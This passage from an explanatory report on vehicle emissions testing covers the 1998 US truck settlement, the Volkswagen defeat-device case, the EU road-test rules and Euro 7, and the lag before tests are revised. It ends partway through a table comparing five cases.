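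Caterpillar's settlement (EPA, 2013) set this limit at 7.0 grams per brake horsepower-hour for its heavy truck engines from the end of 1998. Testers averaged emissions over 30 seconds. In that time, a truck cruising at 240 horsepower does 2 brake horsepower-hours of work, so the limit allowed it up to 14 grams of NOx. An engine at three times the old 4.0-gram limit would emit 24 grams in the same 30 seconds and fail. In October 2002 the limit fell to roughly 3 grams per brake horsepower-hour, for NOx and unburned hydrocarbons combined.

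Caterpillar also had to spend $2 million on in-use testing, in four phases:

1. Evaluate portable instruments.
2. Develop test procedures and driving routes.
3. Measure emissions from engines already in service, mainly from model years 1988 to 1998, as a baseline.
4. Check newer engines on the road.

Each route had to take 45 minutes, and at least one had to include 15 minutes at 65 mph or more. The regulators had to approve the plans, but Caterpillar could do the work itself or share it with the other manufacturers.

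The court described each company as having an "independent monitor", but Caterpillar's had to be a Caterpillar employee. The monitor needed ten years' experience with diesel engines, could not be directly responsible for the new technology, and reported to the chief executive. Such an employee would understand the engines better than most outsiders, but would be less independent because Caterpillar paid their salary.

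### Where portable measurement came from

West Virginia University's mobile equipment grew out of the settlement. The manufacturers hired the university for the first two phases, and *Evaluation of Mobile Monitoring Technologies for Heavy-Duty Diesel-Powered Vehicle Emissions* (Gautam, Clark and colleagues, 2000) describes the system the team built with the manufacturers' money. It was an early portable emissions measurement system (PEMS), a set of instruments that measures a vehicle's exhaust as it drives.

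West Virginia University's own report lists on-board systems that came before the university's, from General Motors, Ford, the US Coast Guard and others, the oldest being Caterpillar's from 1982. Even so, WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) calls the university's system the "world's first mobile on-board diesel emissions testing system". EPA was also using its rovers before the settlement. The settlement provided money for a more accurate system and a legal requirement that the system had to satisfy.

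The rover could not meet that requirement because it had no independent readings of the engine's speed and torque (its turning force), so it could not detect when the engine was inside the not-to-exceed zone. It also measured only one of the gases that make up NOx. Over the official test cycle, the university's system came within 0.5% of the laboratory's NOx result, while the rover was off by as much as 7.9%. Over 30-second periods, the university system's readings ranged from about 8% too low to 3% too high. The university was evaluating its own equipment, but it published the less flattering 30-second results.

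The system's one remaining weakness was that it took its torque readings from the engine's own computer, which runs the manufacturer's software. If the computer reports 10% too much torque, the calculated work is 10% too high, and the emissions per unit of work look about 9% lower than they are. Gautam noted that measuring NOx per kilogram of fuel would avoid most of these difficulties.

The project's influence long outlasted the settlement. Kappanna (2015), in *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software*, calls the later in-use emission standards for trucks an outcome of the project. The same university centre later tested Volkswagen's diesel cars.

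### What the new limits missed

The not-to-exceed limit applied only inside the zone, which had a minimum engine speed, so it didn't cover a truck idling at a depot. In slow traffic, an engine might also keep leaving the zone before it had spent the required 30 seconds there. The limit was therefore much better suited to highway driving, which the old test had missed, than to traffic jams. The old test represented city driving, so having both helped, but a truck could still pollute heavily in slow driving that didn't resemble the official cycle.

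*Comparison of a Work-Based Window Method to NTE Method* (Music, 2011) compares the not-to-exceed (NTE) approach with an alternative that divides a trip by how much work the engine has done, instead of how long it stays in a zone.

EPA's 2023 rule for heavy engines contains "off-cycle standards", and the agency can order extra tests to check that engines meet them. But engines built before 20 December 2026 stayed under the older NOx rules, according to J. J. Keller's *Control of Emissions From New and In-use Heavy-duty Highway Engines* (2025). On that timetable, the new standards would first apply to trucks 28 years after the settlement.

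### Did the penalties deter anyone?

In December 2023 the government announced that Cummins, one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlement, would pay $1.675 billion over diesel engines in Ram pickups. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Cummins Agrees to Pay Record-Setting Emissions Penalty* (2023), this was the largest civil penalty ever under the Clean Air Act. The government alleged that 630,000 engines from model years 2013 to 2019 had defeat devices, and that another 330,000, from 2019 to 2023, had undisclosed auxiliary devices. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing and said it had seen no evidence of bad faith.

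If the allegations are true, the 1998 settlement did not permanently deter Cummins. The 1998 penalty may have been too small. EPA estimated in 2002 that bringing an engine from its actual emissions down to the new standard would add an average of $3,620 to the owner's lifetime fuel costs. Owners, not manufacturers, kept that money, but an engine that used less fuel was easier to sell, and a penalty of $64 an engine was a small price for that advantage. Even the settlement's full billion dollars comes to less than $800 an engine. The later Cummins penalty was about $1,750 an engine, which is much more even after adjusting for inflation.

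One company's record can't show how many others obeyed the law because of the settlement. Three other signatories later faced cases over their engines, none of which involved software that behaved differently outside the test. Navistar agreed to pay $52 million over 7,749 engines that had no valid certificate for the 2010 standards (Insurance Journal, 2021), and the U.S. Department of Justice brought a similar case against Detroit Diesel. Caterpillar paid $2.55 million over engines sold without the correct emission controls (Transport Topics, *Caterpillar to Pay $2.55 Million for Sales of Engines*).

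A large penalty also deters less if a company expects to avoid detection. Cummins began its formal review in 2019, after EPA and California's regulator asked questions about that year's new Ram engine. By then the company had been selling the earlier engines for about six years, including some made after Volkswagen was exposed in 2015.

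## The Volkswagen case and testers outside government

A West Virginia University centre learned to measure exhaust from moving trucks because of the 1998 settlement. In 2013 engineers from the centre measured exhaust from three diesel cars as they drove, and the results eventually exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

### How the software recognised a test

On 18 September 2015 EPA issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen. It concerned four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. (CARB is California's Air Resources Board.)

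The software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Michael Horn, who ran Volkswagen's American business, gave the steering wheel as an example when he testified to the U.S. House of Representatives (2016). A car on rollers can cover miles without turning. So can a car on a straight motorway, but its journey wouldn't also match the stops and starts of the city cycle.

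When the software detected a test, it ran the emission controls at full strength. On the road it used a different set of instructions, or *calibration*, that weakened them. The cars had one of two systems for removing NOx:

- A *lean NOx trap* stores the gas and has to clear itself regularly, which takes extra fuel. If it clears itself less often, the car saves fuel, but the trap fills up and lets NOx through.
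- *Selective catalytic reduction* (SCR) sprays a urea solution into the exhaust, and a catalyst then turns the NOx into nitrogen and water. If the car uses less urea, the tank lasts longer but more NOx escapes.

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the cars emitted NOx on the road at up to 40 times the standard. Nearly 500,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen said 11 million were involved worldwide, according to Good Morning America.

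### A study meant to show that diesels were clean

ICCT, the research group that tracks the gap in CO2 figures, paid for the university's study and hoped it would show that diesels sold in America met the limits in ordinary driving. European researchers had found that diesel cars emitted four to seven times the NOx limit on the road. American limits were stricter, so if the cars met them, ICCT could show European legislators that clean diesels were feasible. John German of ICCT later called the scandal "a complete shock" in Automotive World's *ICCT's John German*. *VW's Nemesis and his Zero-Emission Dream* (Jahn, 2016) reports that CARB's deputy head, Alberto Ayala, also hoped that diesels might help with California's pollution. The results are more credible because neither organisation wanted to find high emissions.

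*The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) describes a modest project. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and ICCT awarded it about $69,000. The engineers first planned to drive around West Virginia and northern Florida but, to find suitable cars, moved the work to southern California, where they could also use CARB's certification laboratory. If they had found the cars nearer home, they might have had no laboratory results to compare with the road results.

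The team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW, all of which had covered several thousand miles and showed no fault codes. They drove the cars on five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, including motorways, city streets and hills. One included part of the Los Angeles route that engineers had used in the 1970s to create the American city cycle.

The road results come from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), which did not name the cars. Carder and colleagues named them later.

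| Car | NOx control | NOx on the road | NOx in the official city test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Lean NOx trap | 15–35 times the limit | Half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | SCR | 5–20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW | SCR | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on the hilly route | Not tested |

The Jetta therefore emitted 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. At 35 times the limit, it would emit about 31 kg of NOx over 20,000 km, instead of the 0.9 kg allowed.

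The laboratory comparison ruled out some innocent explanations. Both Volkswagens could control NOx, since they passed the official test easily. The team also checked the portable instrument's accuracy by running it alongside the laboratory's equipment while testing the Passat. Cold starts could not explain the higher NOx on the road, because diesels usually emit more NOx just after a cold start, and only the laboratory test included one.

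### Why the road data did not prove cheating

The exhaust measurements showed how much NOx the cars emitted but not why. An SCR catalyst has to be hot to work well, and slow traffic can let it cool down. The BMW also emitted ten times the limit on the hilly route, so a very high reading in hard driving was not unique to Volkswagen.

The results from the Passat's longest journey were ambiguous too. Over nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, its emissions averaged six times the limit, but it met the limit on fairly flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. The emission controls could have been inadequate for hills and acceleration, or software could have been reducing their effect.

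The researchers suggested that cleaning the Jetta's soot filter might interfere with its NOx trap. The car's NOx emissions rose by 19% to 90% during cleaning, but that increase is too small to explain emissions of at least 15 times the limit.

Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars they tested. They had no access to the software, and under American law, whether a design element is a defeat device depends on what it does and whether a legal exception justifies it. Horn told Congress that after reading about the study he still "had no reason to believe that there was a defeat device".

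### How California got an admission

The university finished its report in May 2014. By July, Volkswagen's engineers had told Horn that the results were correct and that new software would fix the problem. In December the company presented its own test results to CARB and EPA, proposed a recalibration and began a voluntary recall of about 500,000 cars.

Between May and July 2015, CARB technicians ran the cars in the laboratory and on the road to test whether the repair worked. They also tried to solve the problem themselves, but "every time we kept on finding the same result", a CARB spokesman told Good Morning America.

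CARB's compliance letter to Volkswagen describes a test in which technicians repeatedly ran only the second part of the city cycle. NOx emissions kept rising even though the SCR catalyst was hot enough to work, because the car wasn't using enough urea. The test ruled out a cold catalyst as the explanation, and it was run in a laboratory, where hills and traffic couldn't have affected the result.

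CARB shared its results on 8 July. According to the regulator's account, which Representative Joseph Kennedy recited at the House hearing, Volkswagen then disclosed in technical meetings that the cars had a second calibration intended to run only during testing. On 3 September, Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB that this calibration was a defeat device.

The regulators also had leverage that the university lacked, because they could stop next year's cars from going on sale. On 20 July Horn learned that Volkswagen could not get its 2016 diesels certified for sale. He estimated that diesels made up a quarter of the business of Volkswagen's American dealers.

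Horn blamed "a couple of software engineers". Representative Chris Collins, an engineer by training, asked why nobody at Volkswagen had tried to patent the breakthrough if the company believed its engineers had suddenly solved the NOx problem. Later proceedings made Horn's account much harder to believe. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to American criminal charges in 2017, and in May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. Unlike Volkswagen, the truck makers in 1998 could claim that nobody had established what they did.

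A week after the notice of violation, CARB told all manufacturers that it would use enhanced tests to screen diesel cars for defeat devices. By 2 November, less than six weeks later, this screening had led to a second defeat-device case against Volkswagen, this time over 3.0-litre engines, according to CARB's *Defeat Device Screening* (2015). Carder and colleagues later suggested using "surprise" test cycles or changing the official ones periodically, to make it harder for software to recognise a test.

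### Other testers, and what they could do

In October 2014, almost a year before the notice, ICCT published a broader study, *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (Franco, Posada Sánchez and colleagues, 2014). It combined road measurements of 15 cars from six manufacturers, taken over 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving. On average the cars emitted 7.1 times the European NOx limit. The best car just met the limit, and the worst emitted 25.4 times the limit. Much of the NOx came in bursts of a few seconds, usually during ordinary events such as climbing a hill or accelerating onto a motorway.

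The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, paid for this work. Other organisations supplied the European data, so ICCT did not have to obtain most of the cars. All but one of these organisations belonged to the European Commission's working group on road testing. The sample was probably larger than ICCT could have afforded alone, but ICCT had no control over which cars the others had chosen. The report identified the cars only by letters, so buyers couldn't use it to avoid the worst ones.

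The study was a strong argument for road testing in Europe, which the Commission was already preparing. It did not expose a defeat device, and nobody compelled the manufacturers to explain individual results the way CARB had compelled Volkswagen.

ADAC, Germany's motoring club and the largest in Europe, had far more opportunity than a university with $69,000. It tests up to 150 models a year and publishes the results in its members' magazine. Greens/EFA's *EMIS hearing 21 June 2016* (2016) reports that ADAC's head of emissions testing told a European Parliament inquiry that the club had seen irregularities for more than ten years but had not informed the authorities. Greens/EFA, a political group in the Parliament, was highly critical of the industry, so its account may not be neutral.

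ADAC got its test cars from the manufacturers, and a manufacturer can prepare a car that it lends out. Borrowing cars would not have hidden Volkswagen's software, which was also in the cars that customers bought. But a club that needs manufacturers' cars every year may be reluctant to accuse them of cheating, whereas West Virginia University didn't depend on Volkswagen for anything.

ADAC's witness also said the club couldn't analyse engine software and that this was a job for the approval authorities. But Greens/EFA's *Hearing of Mr Alexander Dobrindt* (2016) reports that testing facilities and authorities had told the inquiry they were responsible only for applying the official laboratory test, not for enforcing the ban on defeat devices. European law had banned these devices for years by September 2015, but Greens/EFA's *National technical services and type approval authorities* (2016)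 reports that a witness from the German authority claimed he had never heard the term "defeat device" before then.

So ADAC could have reported its suspicions and still achieved very little. The American study succeeded partly because its engineers could get cars and test them on the road with a portable instrument, but ADAC's failure suggests that this was not enough. The American engineers also had the support of CARB, which had helped with the laboratory tests, understood the results and had the power to pursue them.

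Some testers measure emissions without obtaining a car, using *remote sensing*. An instrument beside the road shines a beam through the exhaust of passing cars, while a camera reads their number plates so that researchers can look up the models. The TRUE Initiative, backed by ICCT and the road-safety charity the FIA Foundation, has used these readings to compare car models. The cars' software can't recognise the measurement as a laboratory test, and manufacturers can't prepare the cars for it. But each reading lasts less than a second and may catch a car during a brief burst of NOx, so researchers need many readings of the same model. Even then, a high average doesn't explain why the model pollutes.

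Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, combined its own road tests with lawsuits. Its money comes from donations, grants and income from enforcing consumer law. When the German authority approved a software update for a Volkswagen diesel, the group challenged the approval in court. The dispute was about software that reduced emission control in cool weather, which is harder to judge than software that recognises a test. In November 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that recognised environmental groups must be able to challenge such approvals in court, so an outside group could ask a court to act when the regulator would not.

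### Engine protection or a defeat device?

Many diesels send some of their exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature and reduces NOx. In cold weather this can leave deposits in valves and coolers. Manufacturers therefore programmed cars to recirculate less exhaust outside a certain range of air temperatures, called a *thermal window*.

The old European laboratory test took place at 20 to 30°C. A car that recirculates exhaust fully only above 15°C will always do so in that test but often won't on the road. Its software doesn't have to recognise the test, and on a warm day the car would also recirculate exhaust fully in traffic.

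In July 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled on Volkswagen diesels whose software kept emission control fully working only between 15 and 33°C. The court decided that the software was a defeat device because temperatures outside that range are normal in the EU. A manufacturer could justify such software only if it was strictly necessary to prevent immediate engine damage serious enough to make driving dangerous. Even then, the software would not be allowed if it had to reduce emission control for most of the year. That condition matters here because the average temperature in Europe is about 14°C, which is below the range.

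The English High Court reached a very different conclusion in July 2026. Around 1.6 million people had brought claims against manufacturers including Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën and Renault-Nissan, according to the High Court's *Pan NOx judgment summary* (2026). The judge, Sara Cockerill, decided that something is a defeat device only if it detects an official test and is intended to make the emission controls work better during it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Judgment handed down in the Pan-NOx emissions litigation* (2026).

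On that definition, most of the claims failed. The court examined 20 sample vehicles and found prohibited devices in three, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models, according to Leigh Day (2026), a law firm that represented claimants. One of the prohibited devices, fitted to some Mercedes cars, worked through the temperature of the coolant. Mercedes had removed it in an update in December 2015, three months after the Volkswagen scandal broke, as Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports. Mercedes-Benz, the claimants' lawyers and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were all considering appeals, according to Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026).

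The English judge was interpreting the same 2007 EU regulation. It defines a defeat device as a design element that senses temperature or other variables and makes emission controls less effective in normal driving. The definition doesn't mention recognising a test, which favours the EU court's reading. American law defines defeat devices in much the same way.

The narrower reading of "defeat device" leaves a large loophole. A manufacturer could limit full emissions control to a range of temperatures that included those in the laboratory but excluded most European weather. The extra pollution would be the same as if the software had recognised the test. The best argument for the narrower reading is that every engine has to adjust to temperature, and manufacturers would constantly have to defend ordinary engineering if every such adjustment could count as a defeat device. But the regulation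 already has exceptions for these adjustments, including one for protecting the engine.

Clearer rules could have prevented some of this confusion. Günter Verheugen, a former European commissioner for industry, first told the Parliament's inquiry that the legislation was absolutely clear. By the end of the hearing he conceded that the exceptions "should have been formulated with greater clarity", according to Greens/EFA's *Disappointing performance from Verheugen leaves many questions unanswered* (2016). Volkswagen's technology chief, Ulrich Eichhorn, argued that the NOx limits applied only in the laboratory. Greens/EFA's *Dr Ulrich Eichhorn, Chief Technology Officer, Volkswagen Group* (2016) notes that Renault's representative had made the same argument, although the regulation required cars to meet the limits in normal use.

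Outside testers can help answer part of this question. They can drive a car at 10°C and at 20°C and measure how much more NOx it emits in the cold. They can also test a competitor's car with similar equipment. If that car's emissions stay low in the same weather, the first manufacturer will find it harder to argue that its engine needs the protection. But the competitor may have used more durable parts. Finding out what would happen to the first engine without its thermal window requires design records and long-term tests that usually only the manufacturer has. American regulators can demand that evidence.

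## Measuring emissions on the road

Since September 2017, a new car model in the EU has had to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. The road test, called *Real Driving Emissions* (RDE), sets limits on NOx and the number of fine particles. European Commission researchers started studying the method in 2007, well before the Volkswagen scandal, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023).

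### How the road test works

Technicians fit portable instruments to the car, and a driver takes it out in ordinary traffic for 90 to 120 minutes. About a third of the distance is urban driving, a third rural and a third motorway, classified by the car's speed. *NOX emissions from heavy-duty and light-duty diesel vehicles in the EU* (Muncrief, 2016) describes a version in which anything up to 60 km/h counts as urban and anything above 90 km/h as motorway. The car must also stand still for 6–30% of the urban part.

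The rules also limit the test conditions. ICCT (2022) gives the normal temperature range as 0 to 30°C, with an extended range down to −7°C and up to 35°C. The normal range originally began at 3°C. The normal altitude limit is 700 metres, and the extended limit is 1,300. Testers divide emissions measured in the extended ranges by 1.6, so a car that emits 160 mg/km in those conditions counts as emitting 100. The route can't climb too much, and the driver can't accelerate too hard or too gently.

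Afterwards, engineers check whether the trip was valid. They divide it into overlapping sections and compare the CO2 emissions in each with the car's result in the WLTP, the current laboratory test. If too few sections come close enough, the trip doesn't count.

The last step is to calculate the result. At first the rules allowed two statistical methods, both of which gave less weight to unusually hard or gentle driving. According to DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the rules, the measured figure has normally been used without adjustment since a revision published in 2018. But if the car's CO2 emissions on the trip exceed its WLTP result by more than 20–30%, engineers multiply the NOx figure by a number below one, presumably because such high fuel use suggests a very demanding trip.

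### The pass rule

A car's emissions on the road may not exceed the legal limit multiplied by a *conformity factor*. The NOx limit is 80 mg/km for diesel cars and 60 mg/km for petrol cars.

| Stage and start date | NOx factor | Diesel maximum | Petrol maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP, September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km | 126 mg/km |
| Euro 6d, January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km | 86 mg/km |
| Euro 6e, September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km | 66 mg/km |

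The car has to stay under the maximum both over the whole trip and over the urban part alone. A diesel that averaged 150 mg/km overall but 180 mg/km in town would have failed even under the 2017 limit. Without the urban rule, a manufacturer could have offset high emissions in the city with low emissions on the motorway, although NOx does much of its harm in cities.

### Instrument error or a weaker limit?

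The Commission justified the factor by arguing that portable instruments are less accurate than laboratory equipment. Paris, Brussels and Madrid, which were trying to reduce air pollution, sued because they saw the factor as raising the legal limit from 80 mg/km to 168 mg/km.

The cities had the stronger argument about the first factor, 2.1. DieselNet reports that the Commission's own allowance for instrument error was 0.5 at the time, which is 40 mg/km for a diesel car. The factor of 2.1 gave manufacturers an extra 88 mg/km. The remaining 48 mg/km looks like a concession to give them time to redesign their cars. The Joint Research Centre attributes the whole factor to uncertainty in the instruments and the procedure, and the factor's later reduction to better technology. But the Commission had set both the 2.1 and a lower value for 2020 in the same 2016 regulation, before any limits applied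 to the test, so most of that reduction can't have been a response to better instruments.

The later factors are easier to defend. An instrument that reads 20% too high could fail a car that meets the limit. Some margin prevents this, but it also passes a car that emits slightly too much. Engineers can determine by experiment how large the margin should be. After a review based on more than 550 tests, the Commission's researchers concluded that the margin for NOx could fall from 0.43 to 0.23, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*. The Euro 6e rules lowered it further, to 0.10. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) cites this research but adds that changes to the calculation should accompany the lower margin, so better instruments may not explain all of the drop.

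In December 2018 the General Court of the European Union ruled for the cities, but it left the factors in force for the time being to avoid a legal vacuum. *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018) explains that the NOx limit was an essential part of a law that the Commission had no power to amend. The judges added that with a difference this large, the road test could not show whether a car met the Euro 6 standard.

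Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. Agence Europe's *Dieselgate* reports that Advocate General Michal Bobek, an adviser to the higher court, recommended rejecting the appeals from Germany and Hungary. But in January 2022 the court overturned the ruling because it found that the cities had no right to sue. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022), the regulation didn't directly concern the cities because it didn't stop them from restricting polluting cars on their own streets. The court never decided whether the Commission had been entitled to multiply the limit.

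Meanwhile, the Commission had asked legislators to put the factors into law. The European Parliament wanted to abolish them by the end of September 2022. The member states objected that portable instruments were still too inaccurate, and by April 2021 the two sides had not agreed.

### Whether cars became cleaner

*Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* (Meyer, Bernard and colleagues, 2023) reviews the evidence on diesels approved before the road test was introduced. On the road, Euro 5 cars emitted an average of 4.1 times their NOx limit and Euro 6 cars 4.5 times. In about 700,000 roadside remote sensing readings from several European cities between 2011 and 2017, no family of Euro 5 or Euro 6 diesel engines met its limit on average, and more than half exceeded it at least fivefold.

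The best evidence on newer cars comes from the Joint Research Centre, which has put 117 cars through the road test since 2015. About a quarter were older models that had never had to pass the test, and most of the diesels among them exceeded their limits, some emitting several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 newer cars passed.

This is a large improvement. If Euro 6 diesels used to average 4.5 times the limit, they emitted about 360 mg/km, while a newer diesel must emit no more than 168 mg/km in normal test conditions to pass. Petrol cars improved less because there was less to correct. DieselNet also credits the road test with making particulate filters common on petrol cars.

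The Commission was judging its own rule, though it has published the data. Ninety cars is also a fairly small sample. If 2% of all models would fail, a random sample of 90 would still contain no failures about one time in six. The researchers drove within the permitted conditions, so the results don't cover what the same cars emit outside them. Roadside instruments could help measure those emissions, but Meyer and colleagues studied only older cars, so their readings provide a baseline but not a before-and-after comparison.

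It's also hard to separate the effect of the test from that of the Volkswagen scandal, which broke two years before the test became compulsory and had already given manufacturers good reason to clean up their diesels. Trucks offer a useful comparison because their road tests began before the scandal.

### Why trucks were already cleaner

Europe introduced on-road tests for heavy trucks with the Euro VI standard, which Muncrief says became mandatory for new engine types in 2014. She compared data on 24 Euro VI trucks and buses with measurements of Euro 6 diesel cars from before the road test for cars. The trucks and buses averaged 210 mg of NOx per kilometre, compared with 480–560 mg for the cars, even though they burned about five times as much fuel. Trucks had emitted up to 4.8 times their limit under the previous standard, but the highest result under Euro VI was 1.7 times the limit, and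 the average was below it.

The truck rules were stricter than the first rules for cars in several ways.

| | Trucks, Euro VI | Cars, first road test with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles tested | At least three engines per family, already in service | One pre-production car per family |
| Timing | About 18 months after sale, then every two years | Once, before approval |
| NOx factor | 1.5 | 2.1 |
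| Altitude | Up to about 1,700 m | Up to 700 m, or 1,300 m with an allowance |

The trucks improved before September 2015, so the Volkswagen scandal can't explain their improvement. This makes it more plausible that the road test also helped reduce car emissions. But the road test was only one of several changes in Euro VI. The legal limit also fell by more than three-quarters, and the laboratory test gained a cold start, more idling and extra measurements at randomly chosen engine speeds and loads.

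The data also have limits. Some came from a Finnish laboratory, which measured its vehicles on rollers. The rest came from official in-service tests, for which manufacturers choose the vehicles, subject to the authority's approval.

Trucks also had a commercial advantage. More than 99% of new heavy vehicles in the EU were diesels, so every manufacturer faced a similar cost for cleaning up the exhaust. Diesel cars have to compete with petrol cars, whose NOx is cheap to control, and small diesel cars have little room for the equipment. Muncrief still saw no technical reason why a car's emission controls should work over a narrower range of temperatures and altitudes than a truck's.

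### What a manufacturer can still exploit

Road tests vary with the route, traffic and weather, so software like Volkswagen's would have no fixed pattern to detect. It could check for the required mix of urban, rural and motorway driving, but it could confirm that mix only near the end of the trip, after the instruments had measured most of the exhaust. The manufacturer's safest strategy is to keep the emission controls working on any trip that might be a test.

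Some journeys still fall outside the conditions allowed in an official road test. A car's software can rule out a test by detecting that it's −10°C outside, or that the car is climbing a mountain pass at 1,500 metres. The ban on defeat devices still applies in these conditions, but no official road test checks the emissions. Meyer and colleagues want future tests to cover a wider range of conditions, including steeper climbs and harder driving.

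The test also understates emissions on short trips. The first rules left out the cold start, and although a 2017 revision added it, the test averages the extra emissions over a longer distance. If a cold engine emits an extra gram of NOx before its catalyst warms up, that adds 40 mg/km over 25 km of urban driving in a test, but 200 mg/km over a 5 km drive to the shops.

The choice of test day and the way the data are processed can also lower the NOx result. Humid air cools combustion, and Muncrief notes that testing in hot, humid weather can lower the NOx leaving the engine by more than 20%. Neither the truck rules nor the car rules corrected for this. The correction for high CO2 compares the trip with the car's WLTP result, which gives manufacturers an incentive to get an unrealistically low CO2 figure in the laboratory. The car then appears to be working unusually hard on the road, which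 could also reduce its official NOx result.

In the road test for trucks, engineers excluded from the result any section of the trip in which the engine averaged less than about 20% of its maximum power. A truck crawling through a city could therefore emit a lot of NOx that didn't count. Regulators later lowered the threshold to 10%.

### Checks on cars in service

Muncrief pointed out that when the road test covered only pre-production cars, a manufacturer could have passed it and then changed the software in the cars it sold. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016), the first of the RDE rules, also acknowledged that one test at approval can't cover the full range of traffic and weather. From 2019, the road test therefore became part of the checks on cars in service, up to five years old or 100,000 km.

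The manufacturer and the authority that approved the car must carry out these checks. Laboratories, the Commission, other countries' authorities and qualified third parties may carry out parts of them. This makes it harder for the manufacturer to benefit from a favourable route or a humid day, because it doesn't know who will test the car next or where.

Third parties also get information that West Virginia University's engineers lacked in 2013. On request, a manufacturer must hand over a document describing the conditions in which its software changes the emission controls. Cars approved under the later stages of Euro 6e must also signal, through the diagnostic port, when such a change is active. A tester who measures high NOx at 2°C can then check whether the software had changed the controls and look up the manufacturer's reason. This helps with disputes about engine protection but is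 less useful against deliberate cheating, since a manufacturer that hides such a change is unlikely to program the car to signal it.

However, a third party can't order a recall. If a car fails, the third party has to notify the authority that approved it, which then deals with the manufacturer. The same article of the regulation provides a way to resolve disagreements between two authorities, but not between an authority and a third party. An authority reluctant to act against a local manufacturer could still cause delay.

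The Commission's own powers are a partial remedy. It has been responsible for checking cars since September 2020, and under the EU's 2018 type-approval regulation it can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules. Actual fines could be lower, but the maximum could be a serious threat to a company that expected the Commission to test its cars. With 117 cars tested on the road in about eight years, many models will never have been tested.

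### What Euro 7 changes

The next standard, Euro 7, began to apply to new types of cars and vans on 29 November 2026. It will apply to all new cars and vans a year later, except those from small manufacturers, which have until July 2030, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025). Libnanews' *Euro 7* gives 29 May 2028 as the first date for heavy trucks and buses.

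CarAdvice's *European Union formally passes strict Euro 7 emissions rules into law* reports that Euro 7 keeps the Euro 6 exhaust limits for cars but is stricter on solid particles. Testers now count particles down to 10 nanometres across instead of 23. The standard also adds limits on brake dust and minimum requirements for battery life, and limits on tyre wear will follow.

Euro 7 lowers the conformity factor for NOx to 1, or 1.2 for older cars in an "additional lifetime", according to a presentation from IEA AMF, an international research programme on vehicle fuels. But a diesel with a raw reading of 88 mg/km would probably still pass, because Euro 7 takes its road procedure from a United Nations regulation that, according to DieselNet, has the same instrument margins as Euro 6e. The methods for cars must also reflect those of Euro 6, so the range of permitted test conditions is likely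 to stay roughly the same.

The new rules against cheating ban "manipulation strategies" and require authorities to look for them with a variety of tests. The screening focuses on cars that detect test conditions and change their emissions in a way the manufacturer didn't document at approval. It would have caught Volkswagen, but it might miss a documented thermal window that reduces emission control below −7°C whether or not the car is being tested.

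Continuous monitoring could cover some of what the road test leaves out. Each car must have a system that tracks its emissions as it drives and can report problems to the driver, a mechanic or the authorities, in some cases wirelessly. Origo's *Komoly felügyeletet kapnak az új autók, véget érhet az emissziós trükközés* (2026), a Hungarian news report, predicts that the system will expose owners who remove particle filters or block exhaust gas recirculation. Official in-service checks do little to catch this tampering because they use properly maintained cars. The system can also collect data on short trips and in severe cold, but its readings come from the manufacturer's sensors and software. An independent tester could check them against portable instruments fitted to the same car on the same trip.

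## The delay between evidence and revision

European Commission researchers started testing cars' emissions on the road in March 2007, but no car had to meet an on-road NOx limit until September 2017. *Revision lag* is the time from the first public evidence that a test has failed to a binding change in the test. It has four parts. Officials have to notice the failure, investigators have to find its cause, whoever controls the test has to decide on a change, and manufacturers need time to adapt before the change applies.

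The parts can overlap, and a regulator can change a test without ever finding the cause. The lag also excludes any time when only the manufacturer knows about the problem. American truck engines had been emitting too much NOx on the highway for about ten years before EPA, by its own account, found out.

### Five cases compared

The lag is the time from the first evidence to the date the change first took effect. IIHS ratings are not binding, so for the two IIHS tests the table uses the date when results began to affect ratings or awards.

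| Case | First public evidence | Official acknowledgement | Change adopted | Change took effect | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small overlap, driver's side | Between 1995 and 2012 | 2012 | 2012 | 2012 | At most 17 years |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | 2016 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 awards | 1–2 years |
| Truck NOx, US | 1997, or 1989–91 | October 1998 | October 1998 | End of 1998, then stricter limits in October 2002 | 1–2 years, or 7–9 |
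| Car NOx, EU | 2004–05, or November 2010 | November 2010 | October 2015 | September 2017 (new models), September 2019 (all new cars) | 12–13 years, or 7 |
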